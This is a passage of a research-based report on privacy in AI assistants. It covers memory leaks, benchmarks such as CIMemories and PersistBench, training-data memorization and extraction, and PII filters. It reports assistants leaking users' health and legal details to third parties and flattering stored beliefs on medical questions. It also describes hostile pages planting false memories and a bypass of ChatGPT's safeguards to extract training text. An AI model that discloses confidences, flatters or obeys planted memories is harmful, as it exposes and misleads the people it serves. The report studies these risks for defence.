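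The study cannot show where the facts missing from the memory page were stored. Some facts still came up after the researchers had deleted both the chats and the memory, so some of the missing facts may have come from chat logs that outlasted deletion rather than from a hidden memory. Either way, the memory page can understate what will come up later. The study also covers only two invented people.

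### Contextual integrity

Whether a stored fact does harm depends largely on where it goes. Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity defines a privacy violation as a flow of information that breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. According to Taheri and colleagues, those norms depend on the type of information, its sender, recipient and subject, and the terms on which it moves, called the transmission principle.

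When the woman in the example explains why she wants Fridays off, she is giving health information, mainly about herself, to an assistant she has asked for help. The unspoken understanding is that it will use the explanation to write a good letter. If the letter mentions the miscarriage, the information reaches her manager, who has power over her pay and did not need to know, and she has not agreed to that. If the assistant is helping her prepare for a doctor's appointment, the same information belongs in her notes. The miscarriage may also be her partner's loss, and the partner was not there to agree to anything.

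Labeling a fact "private" can't determine in advance whether an assistant should bring it up, because the same fact can be appropriate in one message and harmful in another. Memory makes the problem worse by separating facts from their circumstances. For example, the entry "Had a miscarriage in March" doesn't record why the user shared it.

Bringing up a sensitive disclosure uninvited can be a violation even if only the user sees it. *HUSH-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant does this when the user's current request gives it no reason to. Suppose a user who has told the assistant about a loss asks for ideas for a weekend away next March, and the reply mentions the anniversary of that loss.

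### Private facts in messages to other people

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a test based on the theory. It uses 10 fictional people with an average of 147 facts each, covering subjects such as health, money, legal trouble and relationships. Each person has about 46 writing tasks with a named recipient, such as a loan application to a bank or a request to a landlord. GPT-5 judged whether each fact belonged in each message from the viewpoint of three kinds of people, from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned. The researchers kept only the pairings for which all three judgments matched, which limits the test to clear cases.

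The researchers then put all of a person's memories in the prompt and had each model write five drafts of every message. A fact counted as leaked if even one draft revealed it to someone who should not have it. They also measured how many of the necessary facts each model included in its messages.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Needed facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
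| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-4o leaked least, but it also left out the most information that recipients needed. The leaks included a divorce case number sent to a company's benefits coordinator and a suspended nursing licence mentioned to a landlord. Models often chose the right subject and then gave too much detail about it. In the letter about Fridays, a manager might reasonably expect to hear that the reason is medical, but a model may also name the medicine.

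These are not the odds that any one email will leak a secret. If a draft reveals a particular fact with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* drafts reveals it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each letter to someone who shouldn't know about the miscarriage has a 1% chance of mentioning it, there is an 18% chance that at least one of 20 such letters will. GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it wrote five drafts of each message, the figure reached 25.1%. It would have been about 40% if the drafts were independent and every fact were equally likely to leak, so some facts probably leak repeatedly while others rarely do. Violations also rose as the researchers added irrelevant private facts to the memory, while the share of needed facts that the assistant included stayed constant. A user who confides more therefore faces more risk even if the assistant is no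 more useful.

The test may have encouraged oversharing, because its prompt asked for a "complete message" and told the model to consider the memories. It also used fictional people and models from 2025 or earlier. Still, Jarin and colleagues produced a similar leak in a commercial product. Of the five assistants they tested, only Gemini sent emails on its own, and its emails to an outside address disclosed 59 of the 83 facts at least once, including an emergency procedure after a miscarriage. None of these facts appeared in the conversation that produced the email, so they had to come from memory. The researchers designed their requests to draw the facts out, so the result shows that such leaks can happen but not how often.

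Training can affect how discreetly a model uses memory. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which reuses the CIMemories profiles, describes how a model fine-tuned for helpfulness may start to volunteer private memories, such as by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that trains on users' chats to make its assistant more helpful would need to check that the training has not also made the assistant more likely to disclose private information.

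### Irrelevant recall and flattery

*PersistBench* covers conversations in which only the user reads the reply. It has 500 examples, each with a question and 4 to 16 invented memories. In 200 of them, a model fails if it brings in memories from an unrelated part of the user's life. In another 200, the question needs an objective answer, and the model fails if it changes that answer to suit a belief or trait in the memories, which researchers call sycophancy. The remaining 100 test whether the model uses relevant memories.

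The median failure rate across the 18 models was 53% on tests for irrelevant recall and 97.8% on tests for flattery. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates, 4% and 59%, but it missed useful memories in 23% of the cases that required them. Claude Opus 4.5 missed them in 2% of those cases, but failed 18% of the tests for irrelevant recall and 87.5% of those for flattery.

The flattery result matters most for health. Suppose the assistant has stored "User thinks antidepressants only mask problems", and the user asks whether she can stop taking sertraline. A reply that defers to the note could encourage her to stop without seeing a doctor. Health questions had the lowest flattery rate of any subject, but models still failed 89% of them on average.

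The researchers built these examples by searching for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted an example as a failure if even one of three replies was bad. The percentages therefore overstate how often an ordinary user would see the problem. But memory was clearly part of the cause, because flattery fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories. Irrelevant recall fell by a factor of 2 to 12 when they swapped memories between examples at random, which suggests that models mostly misuse memories that share a theme with the question.

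### Facts that no single conversation contains

An assistant can also reveal something that the user never directly told it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another. In a third, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Anyone with all three pieces of information can work out where the user is going and why. If the user then asks for a packing list for the appointment, the assistant might mention the counselling.

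Their benchmark, MemJoin, contains 288 invented cases of this kind. The later task never requires the secret, and the researchers checked that no single conversation reveals it. They tested six memory systems with the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which wrote three answers per case. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two answers connected the right person to the sensitive service, the place and the date.

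The six memory systems disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. The rate was 22.9% when the model received the full conversations instead of memories, and zero when it received no history. The memory systems disclosed less partly because they failed to save or retrieve some of the clues, but storing facts as memories sometimes made them easier to connect. A-Mem, which links related notes, disclosed the secret in 40 cases, including 15 in which the model did not disclose it when given the full history.

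In a separate test, Yang and colleagues replaced the names and codes that linked the records, but left the service, place and date visible. A-Mem's disclosure rate fell from 16.4% to 7.7%, and that of MemGPT, another of the six systems, from 15.0% to 1.9%. A filter that checks memories one at a time would miss this risk, because each memory is harmless until it is linked to the others. The cases were invented, language models graded them, and the small model completed only 13% to 20% of the tasks, so the rates may not carry over to larger assistants.

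### What the fixes cost

The easiest fix is to tell the model to be careful. *CIMemories* tested prompts with increasingly strict privacy instructions on GPT-5, and every reduction in leaks came with a loss of needed facts. The strictest prompts mainly made the model say less. Qwen's reasoning version, which works through a problem before answering, leaked less than its ordinary version and included about as many needed facts. This result is more promising, but it comes from only one family of models.

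Yang and colleagues compared five fixes. For A-Mem, they had these effects:

| Fix | Cases with disclosure | Tasks completed | Full or partial refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% | 7.2% |
| Instruction to share only what the task needs | 13.2% | 20.2% | 2.6% |
| Masking personal details | 0% | 5.2% | 26.9% |
| Replacing names and codes that link records | 5.6% | 19.2% | 14.1% |
| Retrieving one memory instead of up to five | 0% | 13.2% | 9.0% |
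| Filtering the finished answer | 0% | 27.8% | 7.9% |

Masking works by removing information the model needs for its job. Filtering the finished answer looked like the best choice in a test where the researchers told the filter what each task permitted. A real assistant would have to work that out itself, which is the hard part of contextual integrity. Most of the gain in completed tasks also came from tasks that required the answer to leave out unrelated personal details.

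*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to group each user's memories under headings such as health, employment and finance, adding new headings where needed. Across seven models, this reduced irrelevant recall on the PersistBench examples by an average of 8.8 percentage points, and the models missed slightly fewer useful memories. Irrelevant recall still occurred in nearly half of the examples, and the models' flattery barely changed.

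A stricter search removes more irrelevant memories but loses useful ones. When Hannoon and colleagues included only memories whose similarity to the question passed a threshold, irrelevant recall fell from 56.2% to 24.4%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 23.3% to 71.3%. A question about a herbal remedy for low mood may share little wording with a note about sertraline, so a strict search could drop a memory needed to answer the question safely.

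Liu's access rule takes the decision away from the model altogether. It admits a memory *F* into a conversation *C* only if every current viewer, *V*(*C*), belongs to the audience that was present when the assistant recorded it:

$$V(C) \subseteq \mathrm{Aud}(F)$$

If a user mentions her miscarriage in a private chat, she is the only person in that memory's audience. When her manager joins a shared conversation, the rule keeps the memory out of the context window, so the model cannot leak it. If the system cannot tell who is present, it admits only public facts. No forbidden fact got through in 79 invented scenarios, but the rule guarantees that result as long as the software applies it correctly.

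The rule cannot keep the miscarriage out of the letter about Fridays. She is alone with the assistant when she asks for the letter, so the rule lets the assistant use the memory, and the draft may mention the miscarriage. To prevent this, a product would have to treat the recipient of a message as a viewer too. The rule also withholds facts needlessly. If she tells her manager about the miscarriage in person, the assistant will still withhold it in conversations she shares with him, because the label reflects only who was present in the original chat. Liu accepts this because a system that guessed who already knows a secret would sometimes guess wrong.

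### Planted memories

Hostile content can add false memories or extract real ones. A web page, email or document that a user asks an assistant to read may contain text that makes the assistant save an invented fact about her. The false memory can then affect her conversations long afterward. In tests by Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, GPT-5.5 saved such planted memories in up to 99.8% of attempts. The tests ran in an environment that imitated the memory features of real assistants, so the rate in finished products may differ.

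A planted memory can put genuine disclosures at risk. If it falsely records where a user likes her files sent, an assistant with access to her email could send private letters to a stranger. Liu's rule would limit the damage by keeping the memory from reaching people outside the conversation in which the assistant recorded it, but the memory could still mislead the user herself. She could delete it if she noticed it, but noticing is harder when the memory page leaves out much of what the assistant can recall.

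## Can a trained model repeat what one person told it?

If a company trains a model on the conversation about Fridays off and the model repeats it, a stranger could learn about the miscarriage without opening the woman's account. Language models repeat some of their training text, mostly passages that occur in it many times. The evidence suggests that a general assistant is very unlikely to repeat an ordinary message that one person sent once. The risk is higher when someone tells the same story in many chats, or when engineers fine-tune a model on a small set of sensitive records.

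### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability that it produces a passage *y* after a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of the passage's *T* tokens:

$$q(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A model has memorized a training passage if this probability is clearly higher than it would be for a similar passage outside the training data. This comparison is needed because a good model can finish many sentences correctly without having seen them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) score comparable texts that the model cannot have trained on, and call a passage memorized only if it scores higher than they do.

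Extraction means getting a model to output a passage it has memorized. Some memorized passages can't be extracted, because training can make a passage a billion times more likely and still leave it too unlikely to appear. If a stranger could extract the sertraline message, they would read the woman's disclosure in her own words.

Membership inference means working out whether a given text was in a model's training data. Whoever attempts it already has the text, so for a general assistant, a correct answer reveals little more than that the text's author used the product and that the company trained on her chats. For a specialised model, the answer can reveal something sensitive. If a clinic fine-tunes a model only on messages from patients who have lost a pregnancy, anyone who can show that a woman's message was among them learns that she lost a pregnancy.

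### Measuring a secret's exposure

To measure memorization, researchers often plant invented secrets, called canaries, in the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced the usual score, exposure, in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). After training, they have the model score every possible secret of the same format and note where the planted one ranks. If there are |*R*| candidates,

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

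A six-digit code has 1,000,000 candidates. If the model ranks the planted code first, the exposure is log<sub>2</sub>(1,000,000) − log<sub>2</sub>(1), or about 19.9 bits, the maximum. If it ranks the code 500,000th, the exposure is about 1 bit. A code that the model has not memorized can land anywhere in the ranking, so chance alone produces a score near 1 bit. Each further bit halves the number of guesses someone working down the model's list needs to find the code.

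The same ranking works on medicines, which people are more likely to confide than six-digit codes. Someone who knows the woman's name could have a model score 1,000 sentences, each pairing her name with a different drug. If the sentence with sertraline ranked first, its exposure would be about 10 bits. It might rank first only because sertraline is common, so the person would have to repeat the test with other names and see whether sertraline still came first.

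Ranking requires the model's probabilities, which a chat window does not show, and a secret can rank first without the model ever writing it. Someone who can only chat with the model has to ask repeatedly. The formula that gave the odds of a leak across 20 letters, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, also applies here, with *p* as the chance that the model produces the secret on each independent try. If *p* is one in a million, a million tries give a chance of about 63%, and about three million give 95%. The person would also have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. They can check a door code by trying it on the door, but they can't check in the same way whether a stranger had a miscarriage.

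### The early evidence

Carlini, Liu and colleagues used exposure to test Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails. In 2021, Carlini and a larger group tried to extract real training text, rather than planted secrets, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), they recovered hundreds of training passages word for word. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) notes that the passages included people's contact details.

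In 2023, Carlini's group showed that models reproduce more of their training text when the models are larger, when passages recur more often in the data, and when the prompt includes a longer stretch of the original text. The same year, Nasr and colleagues got an earlier version of ChatGPT to output training text despite safeguards meant to prevent it, which showed that a company's finished product could also leak training data.

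### How much a large model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much a model can store by training small models, with up to 20 million weights, on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight, and adding more data did not increase the total. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight.

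Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, its capacity is about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each token of training text. The sertraline message is roughly 25 tokens long, so if that capacity were divided evenly, the message would get 0.05 bits, less than the one bit needed to store a yes-or-no answer.

However, a model does not divide its capacity evenly among texts, and can use thousands of bits to store a famous poem and none for most others. The calculation therefore shows that such a model cannot memorize most of its training data, but not which few passages it has memorized.

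Results are similar for membership inference, which tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. Morris and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights on web text and found that a simple test based on the model's loss on each text got worse as the training data grew. They predict that the test does no better than guessing on the average text once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per weight, and their example model trained on nearly 1,900 per weight.

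Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried a much stronger test. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on random halves of a pool of web texts. For any text *x*, some models had trained on it and others had not. The test takes the loss ℓ of the model under attack on that text and asks which group it resembles:

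$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P(\ell \mid \text{trained on } x)}{P(\ell \mid \text{not trained on } x)}$$

A value well above 1 suggests that *x* was in the training data. The researchers scored the test by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside. Guessing gives 0.5. When models made one pass over a data set of the usual size for them, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. After ten passes over the same data, one model had an AUC of 0.797.

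Hayes and colleagues then took the 1,000 texts that the membership test had marked most confidently as training data. The test was right about 713 of them. They could not extract any of the 713 in practice, because even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success. A successful membership test therefore doesn't mean that a stranger can read the text. The test is also out of reach for most outsiders, since it used 128 comparison models for each model attacked.

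Extraction works far better on published books. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B. They compared each book with one the same author published after the model was trained, to estimate how often the model would produce a given passage without having memorized it. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

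Memorized text was often impractical to extract. With 100,000 tries per passage, someone could expect to extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. The least likely memorized passages had around a 10<sup>−21</sup> chance of appearing on each try, so extracting one at 1,000 tries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered text of well-known books from four companies' production models. But a bestseller, unlike a letter to one manager, probably appears in the training data many times, in copies and quotations.

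Ordinary prose is closer to a private message, and models repeat it at low rates. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. It continued 0.74% of them correctly for 50 tokens, compared with 0.04% of passages written after its training. For 10 tokens the figures were 7.54% and 1.84%, so about a quarter of the short matches could be luck. Many disclosures are also short, so if a model writes "had a miscarriage in March" after a woman's name, the words alone are poor evidence that it learned them from her.

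### Models trained on health records

These rates come from very large collections of mostly public text. A hospital that builds a model for diagnosis has far less data, and nearly all of it is sensitive. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models with 8 billion weights on the records of 10,000 patients at Yale's hospitals. They left names and dates in the records to see what the models would repeat.

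The table gives results for one of the two, Llama 3 Instruct. A reply counts as a match if it reproduces at least 30 consecutive tokens of the record.

| Length of prompt | Matches before fine-tuning | Matches after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 100 tokens | 0.08% | 3.89% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 300 tokens | 4.17% | 23.82% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

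The matches before fine-tuning cannot come from memorizing these records, so the difference between the columns is the better measure of memorization. It grows from about 2 percentage points to about 21. The long prompts would require an attacker who already has much of the record, such as a former employee or a relative.

Across 10,000 replies, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 identifying details, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. Some of the names may belong to doctors, since the researchers' invented example is a doctor's signature. Li and colleagues also read 200 replies that overlapped substantially with the records. They found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed, and 98 other sensitive details, such as drug use, family trauma and treatments, that would have remained even if names had been removed.

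A hospital could try to stop training before memorization sets in, but the model's diagnoses would be less accurate. In the other model, memorization rose sharply from the third or fourth pass over the data, while diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. Llama 3's first diagnosis was correct in 54.8% of cases after fine-tuning, up from 48.6%.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) reports more reassuring results for EHRMamba2, a model that predicts medical codes instead of words. EHRMamba2 was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified hospital records. The researchers gave it part of a patient's record, without any codes for a sensitive condition, and checked whether it predicted that condition in more than 30% of its attempts.

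In this test, knowing only a patient's age revealed nothing. Given the first 50 codes of a record, the model flagged 202 patients for a mental health diagnosis. Of those flags, 72% were correct, but the model found only 11% of the patients who had such a diagnosis. A membership test on 10,000 patients could not reliably identify which ones were in the training data. Yale's model learned from free text that included names, which probably explains much of the difference.

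### What raises the risk

Whether a trained model can repeat a text depends most on how often the text appeared in its training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted invented biographies, along with other texts, in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They included each biography a random number of times, from 0 to 256, to measure the effect of repetition. When the larger model had trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies were enough for an attacker who knew the rest of a biography to recover a missing detail almost every time. Attackers who knew only the person's name did much worse. The larger model also needed fewer copies than the smaller one to memorize a text.

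The timing of the copies also mattered. Models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but memorized texts in the last quarter better than those spread throughout. Wei and colleagues suggest training on sensitive data early. Companies that fine-tune on chats do the opposite, because fine-tuning comes last.

Few people paste the same message 16 times, but someone with depression may describe it in different words in 40 chats. Wei and colleagues tested something similar by training models on paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies, and attackers could still recover personal details. At high repetition, attackers who knew only a person's name did better against the larger model when it had trained on paraphrases. A model trained on many wordings of a fact seems to learn the fact itself, so a user who retells her story could be more exposed than one who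 repeats the same sentence.

*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that the texts models memorized shared many more phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning set than other texts that were learned in a similar way. In a collection of mathematical web pages, the median count of overlaps was 4,700 for one group of memorized texts and 35 for its comparison group. The one exception was Enron, an archive of company emails, where the texts memorized by the model with 1.4 billion weights shared fewer phrases than the others. Enron is the collection most like private correspondence, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to chats.

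A memory feature could also put many copies of a disclosure into the training data, even if the user typed it only once. This would happen if the product added a note such as "User takes sertraline" to every conversation and the company trained on the model's full input.

Whether training on a conversation leads to memorization depends on what the model has to predict. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. They studied a common form of fine-tuning in which the loss covers only the assistant's reply, and the user's message serves as context. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, on about 10,000 examples of questions from bank customers. Some examples included an invented customer name and a four-digit reference code, which the model had to write in its reply.

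When the code appeared in both the customer's message and the reply, the model learned to copy it and remembered almost nothing. After 64 appearances, the median exposure was still below 1.2 bits, close to chance. When the researchers blanked the code out of the message but left it in the reply, the model had to remember it, and the median exposure reached 13.3 bits, the maximum for a four-digit code, by 16 appearances.

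This is mostly good news for the woman in the example, since a letter that mentions the miscarriage would only repeat what she had typed. But if a company's privacy filter removed the miscarriage from her message and missed it in the letter, that would recreate the condition in which the model memorized most. The protection also disappears if a company uses chats for pre-training, where the model also learns to predict her words.

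Other people's data affect the result too. Schwarzschild and colleagues planted codes that each appeared four times and measured a median exposure of 3.4 bits. When the training data also included codes repeated more often, the exposure of the codes that appeared four times rose to the maximum. So nobody can calculate the risk to one person's disclosure from that disclosure alone.

Unusual text is also easier for a model to memorize, according to research that *Beyond Disclosure* summarises. The sentence "I take sertraline" resembles thousands of others, so a model is less likely to memorize it than a full name beside a rare diagnosis and a small employer, which would also identify the person.

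### What lowers it

The easiest protection to apply is deduplication, which means removing repeated passages before training. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that deduplication directly reduces the success of extraction attacks, and *FictionalQA* (2025) adds that it often improves the model as well. It works well on copied web pages but does less for a person who describes the same illness in different words each time, because software that looks for matching text may not find any.

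A model is less likely to memorize a given text when it trains on more data. In the *Hubble* experiments, models trained on 500 billion tokens needed more copies of a biography to memorize it than models trained on 100 billion. This makes memorization less of a risk for general assistants than for hospital models, but only if the chats are mixed into the large data set. If a company pre-trains on trillions of tokens and then fine-tunes on 10,000 sensitive chats, those chats lose most of this protection.

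Companies can also filter out replies that match a long stretch of training text, but such a filter won't catch a reply that states the same private fact in new words. Existing safeguards are imperfect even against long exact copies, since books have been extracted from production models. Other methods change the training itself (differential privacy) or try to correct the model afterwards (unlearning).

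### One mention among trillions of words

Defenders of training on chats can argue that a single mention among trillions of words is rarely recoverable, and for general models the evidence mostly supports them. The average text leaves almost no trace in the weights, and tests of whether a text was in the training data barely beat guessing. Even when a strong test correctly identified training texts, the model was too unlikely to generate them for anyone to extract them.

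A model can still copy a passage that appears only once in its training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined passages of at least 50 tokens that Comma, an open model, had copied from its training data, and counted how often the first 50 tokens of each appeared there. Depending on the type of prompt, those tokens appeared exactly once for 14% to 20% of the passages, and 100 times or more for 29% to 42%. These are shares of the passages that the model copied, so they don't give the odds that it will copy a particular text.

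Even at odds of one in a million, 300 of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week would have an extractable disclosure. Nobody has measured the true rate for chats, and it could be far lower. The reply also depends on people mentioning things only once, and those with lasting conditions, who have the most to tell, are the least likely to do that.

There is no known public case of anyone extracting one user's private chat from a production model. The details extracted from GPT-2 came from web text, and the extraction studies of production models recovered published material. Chats have become public in other ways, such as through shared links that search engines indexed and Mollaeefar and colleagues collected.

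The lack of cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because an outsider who extracted a private chat from a model would have nothing to compare it with. Only the user or the company could confirm that it was real. Cooper and colleagues also stress that failing to extract a text does not show that the model hasn't memorized it, since another method might succeed. A company could get better evidence by planting invented disclosures among its users' chats before training and reporting how many it could extract from the trained model. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe similar tests in reports on Google's models, though their own experiments used public data sets and invented emails, not ChatGPT conversations.

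### Inferring what a person never said

A model can also infer and reveal a private fact it has not memorized. Suppose the woman never mentions a miscarriage but asks how to return a cot, whether she can drink wine again, and how to tell colleagues that her leave is cancelled. A model that never trained on her chats could guess what happened. Researchers call this attribute inference and measure it by the share of personal traits a model guesses correctly from someone's text. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) cites work by Staab and colleagues in which language models inferred people's age, location and occupation from indirect clues.

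It can be hard to tell from a model's output whether it inferred something or memorized it. In one of Tonekaboni and colleagues' cases, the hospital model predicted HIV for a patient whose record showed a very low count of a type of immune cell, which might lead a doctor to suspect the same. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts for a 48-year-old with a history of falls and little else on record. To distinguish inference from memorization, the researchers change details that identify the patient, such as age, and run the model again. If the prediction holds for people of similar ages, the model is probably applying a general pattern, but if a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model may have memorized that patient.

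It is much easier to infer personal details from someone's text than from the weights of a model trained on it. Wei and colleagues trained models on chats planted under invented usernames, then asked the models to pick each user's personality description from ten options. They did little better than chance. In the reverse test, matching a description to one of ten usernames, the best result was 34%, for chats that appeared 64 times in the training data. By contrast, the model in Zaman and Garimella's test could usually infer people's country from their redacted chat histories.

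Keeping chats out of training therefore does little to prevent inference, because the chat log is a better source than the trained model. Anyone who can run a model over the log, whether an employee, a hacker or the assistant itself, can try to infer things the user never stated. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites evidence that such leaks build up across repeated interactions. Researchers have studied inference much less than memorization. *Position* (2025), which argues that privacy is not just memorization, reports that indirect inference accounts for only 5.8% of the published work it reviewed.

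## Can software recognise a sensitive disclosure before it is stored?

A company could avoid much of the risk from memory and training if software removed sensitive disclosures before they were stored. Current software finds names, email addresses and other identifiers fairly well in ordinary English text. It is less reliable at recognising that a message concerns a diagnosis, an abortion or a debt, partly because people disagree about which details are sensitive.

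### Identifiers and sensitive content

An identifier, such as a name or phone number, points to a particular person. Sensitive content is private information that a text reveals, whether or not it names anyone. The sertraline message, for example, contains sensitive content but no name.

Zaman and Garimella used a language model to sort the 428,865 personal messages in the donated ChatGPT histories they studied into 20 categories. Only 2.0% were classed as personal identifiers and 1.9% as account credentials. Physical and mental health made up 5.3%, money 5.9%, and moods, personality and states of mind 11.6%. Software that handled only identifiers and credentials would miss the main subject of about 96% of these messages.

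### Where a filter can sit

A filter can run at several points between the user's keyboard and a future model, and each choice protects against something different.

| Position | What the filter prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| On the user's device, before sending | The company receiving the removed words | Nothing at the company, but the assistant cannot use the words either |
| Before the chat log | Long-term storage of the words | The assistant can use them once, but the user cannot reread them later |
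| Before memory | The words resurfacing in later chats | The chat log, and perhaps training |
| Before human review | Reviewers reading the words | The chat log, and perhaps memory and training |
| Before training | The words influencing future models | The chat log and any memory |

A filter on the device gives the strongest privacy but does the most harm to the answer. If it deletes "sertraline" from a question about herbal remedies, the assistant cannot warn the user about St John's wort. A filter applied before training doesn't affect the answer. It can also process the whole conversation at once, and engineers can run an improved version over old chats before each new training run. But it has to treat both sides of the conversation alike, because Schwarzschild and colleagues found that masking a detail only in the user's message makes a model more likely to memorize it.

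### How OpenAI's Privacy Filter works

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a downloadable model that masks personal details in text. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), developers can use it to clean text before storing it, logging it or training on it. The model has 1.5 billion weights but uses only about 50 million at a time, so it can run in a web browser or on a laptop. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work.

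Unlike a chatbot, Privacy Filter writes nothing. It labels all the tokens of an existing text in a single pass, using the words on both sides of each one. It has eight categories:

- names of private people
- addresses
- email addresses
- phone numbers
- private web addresses
- dates that identify someone
- account numbers
- secrets, such as passwords

Each category has four labels, for a token that begins an item, continues it, ends it or makes up the whole item. A label for ordinary text brings the total to 33. In OpenAI's example "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", "Ben" should be labelled as the beginning of a name, "Morgan" as its end, and "lives" as ordinary text.

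If the program simply took the likeliest label for each token, it could produce impossible results, such as a name that ends without beginning. It therefore picks the best sequence of labels *z* for the whole text of *T* tokens. In simplified form:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_{z} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, s_t(z_t) + b(z_{t-1}, z_t) \,\big]$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>*(*z<sub>t</sub>*) is the model's score for a label at token *t*, and *b* scores the step from one label to the next and rules out impossible steps. Developers can adjust *b* so that the program starts and extends items more readily, masking more text and missing less, or they can do the reverse. Another program then replaces each item with a placeholder, such as "private person".

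### How well it finds identifiers

Two numbers describe a filter's errors. Precision *P* is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of real items that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

On a corrected version of PII-Masking-300k, a collection of invented texts in several languages, Privacy Filter had a precision of 96.79% and a recall of 98.08%, for an F1 of 97.43% when counted by token. When OpenAI counted whole items, such as a complete address, F1 was 94.2%.

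OpenAI made the correction because the collection's labels were incomplete. GPT-5.4 reviewed items that Privacy Filter had flagged but that were not labelled in the collection, and judged about 10,000 of them to be real personal details. People checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with all of them. The correction removes penalties for correct flags, but it cannot find identifiers missing from both the filter's flags and the original labels, so true recall could be lower than 98%.

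OpenAI stress-tested how much the filter depends on nearby clues. It generated short English examples with a clue before the item ("This is my home landline number"), a clue after it, or no clue, and measured recall.

| Position of the clue | All categories | Phone numbers | Addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the item | 86% | 92% | 41% |
| After the item | 71% | 57% | 37% |
| No clue | 58% | 32% | 21% |

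Personal details often appear in chats without any surrounding context. If an assistant asks for a phone number to put in a letter, the user may reply with only the digits. A filter that processes each message separately would miss the question that shows what the digits are.

The filter also does worse on medical text. OpenAI measured an F1 of 54.5% on SPY, a set of invented medical consultations and legal questions. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the SPY training examples, the filter reached 96%. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the original version on 32 benchmarks, counting only exact matches. On the medical part of SPY, its recall was 82% but its precision was only 32%, so about two in three flags were counted as errors. Some of those errors are harmless, because SPY counts only details of the person asking. Masking the manager's name in the sertraline letter, for example,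 would count as an error under SPY's scoring.

The evidence on non-Latin scripts conflicts. In Uppala's tests, F1 fell to 4% for text in Arabic script and 3% for Cyrillic, while OpenAI reported 88% for Arabic and 90% for Russian on its own generated examples. Uppala used encyclopedia-style text full of public figures, whose names Privacy Filter is designed to leave alone, and F1 was only 40% even for English. The choice of text probably explains part of the gap, but a company serving Ukrainian or Persian speakers would have to run its own tests.

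None of these scores covers health information. Privacy Filter has no category for illness, medicine, pregnancy, sexuality, religion or debt. If the woman in the example signed her letter, the filter would mask her name, her manager's name and perhaps "March", but leave in the miscarriage and the sertraline. OpenAI intentionally trained the model to focus on personal identifiers and often preserve other context, and states that it is "not an anonymization tool".

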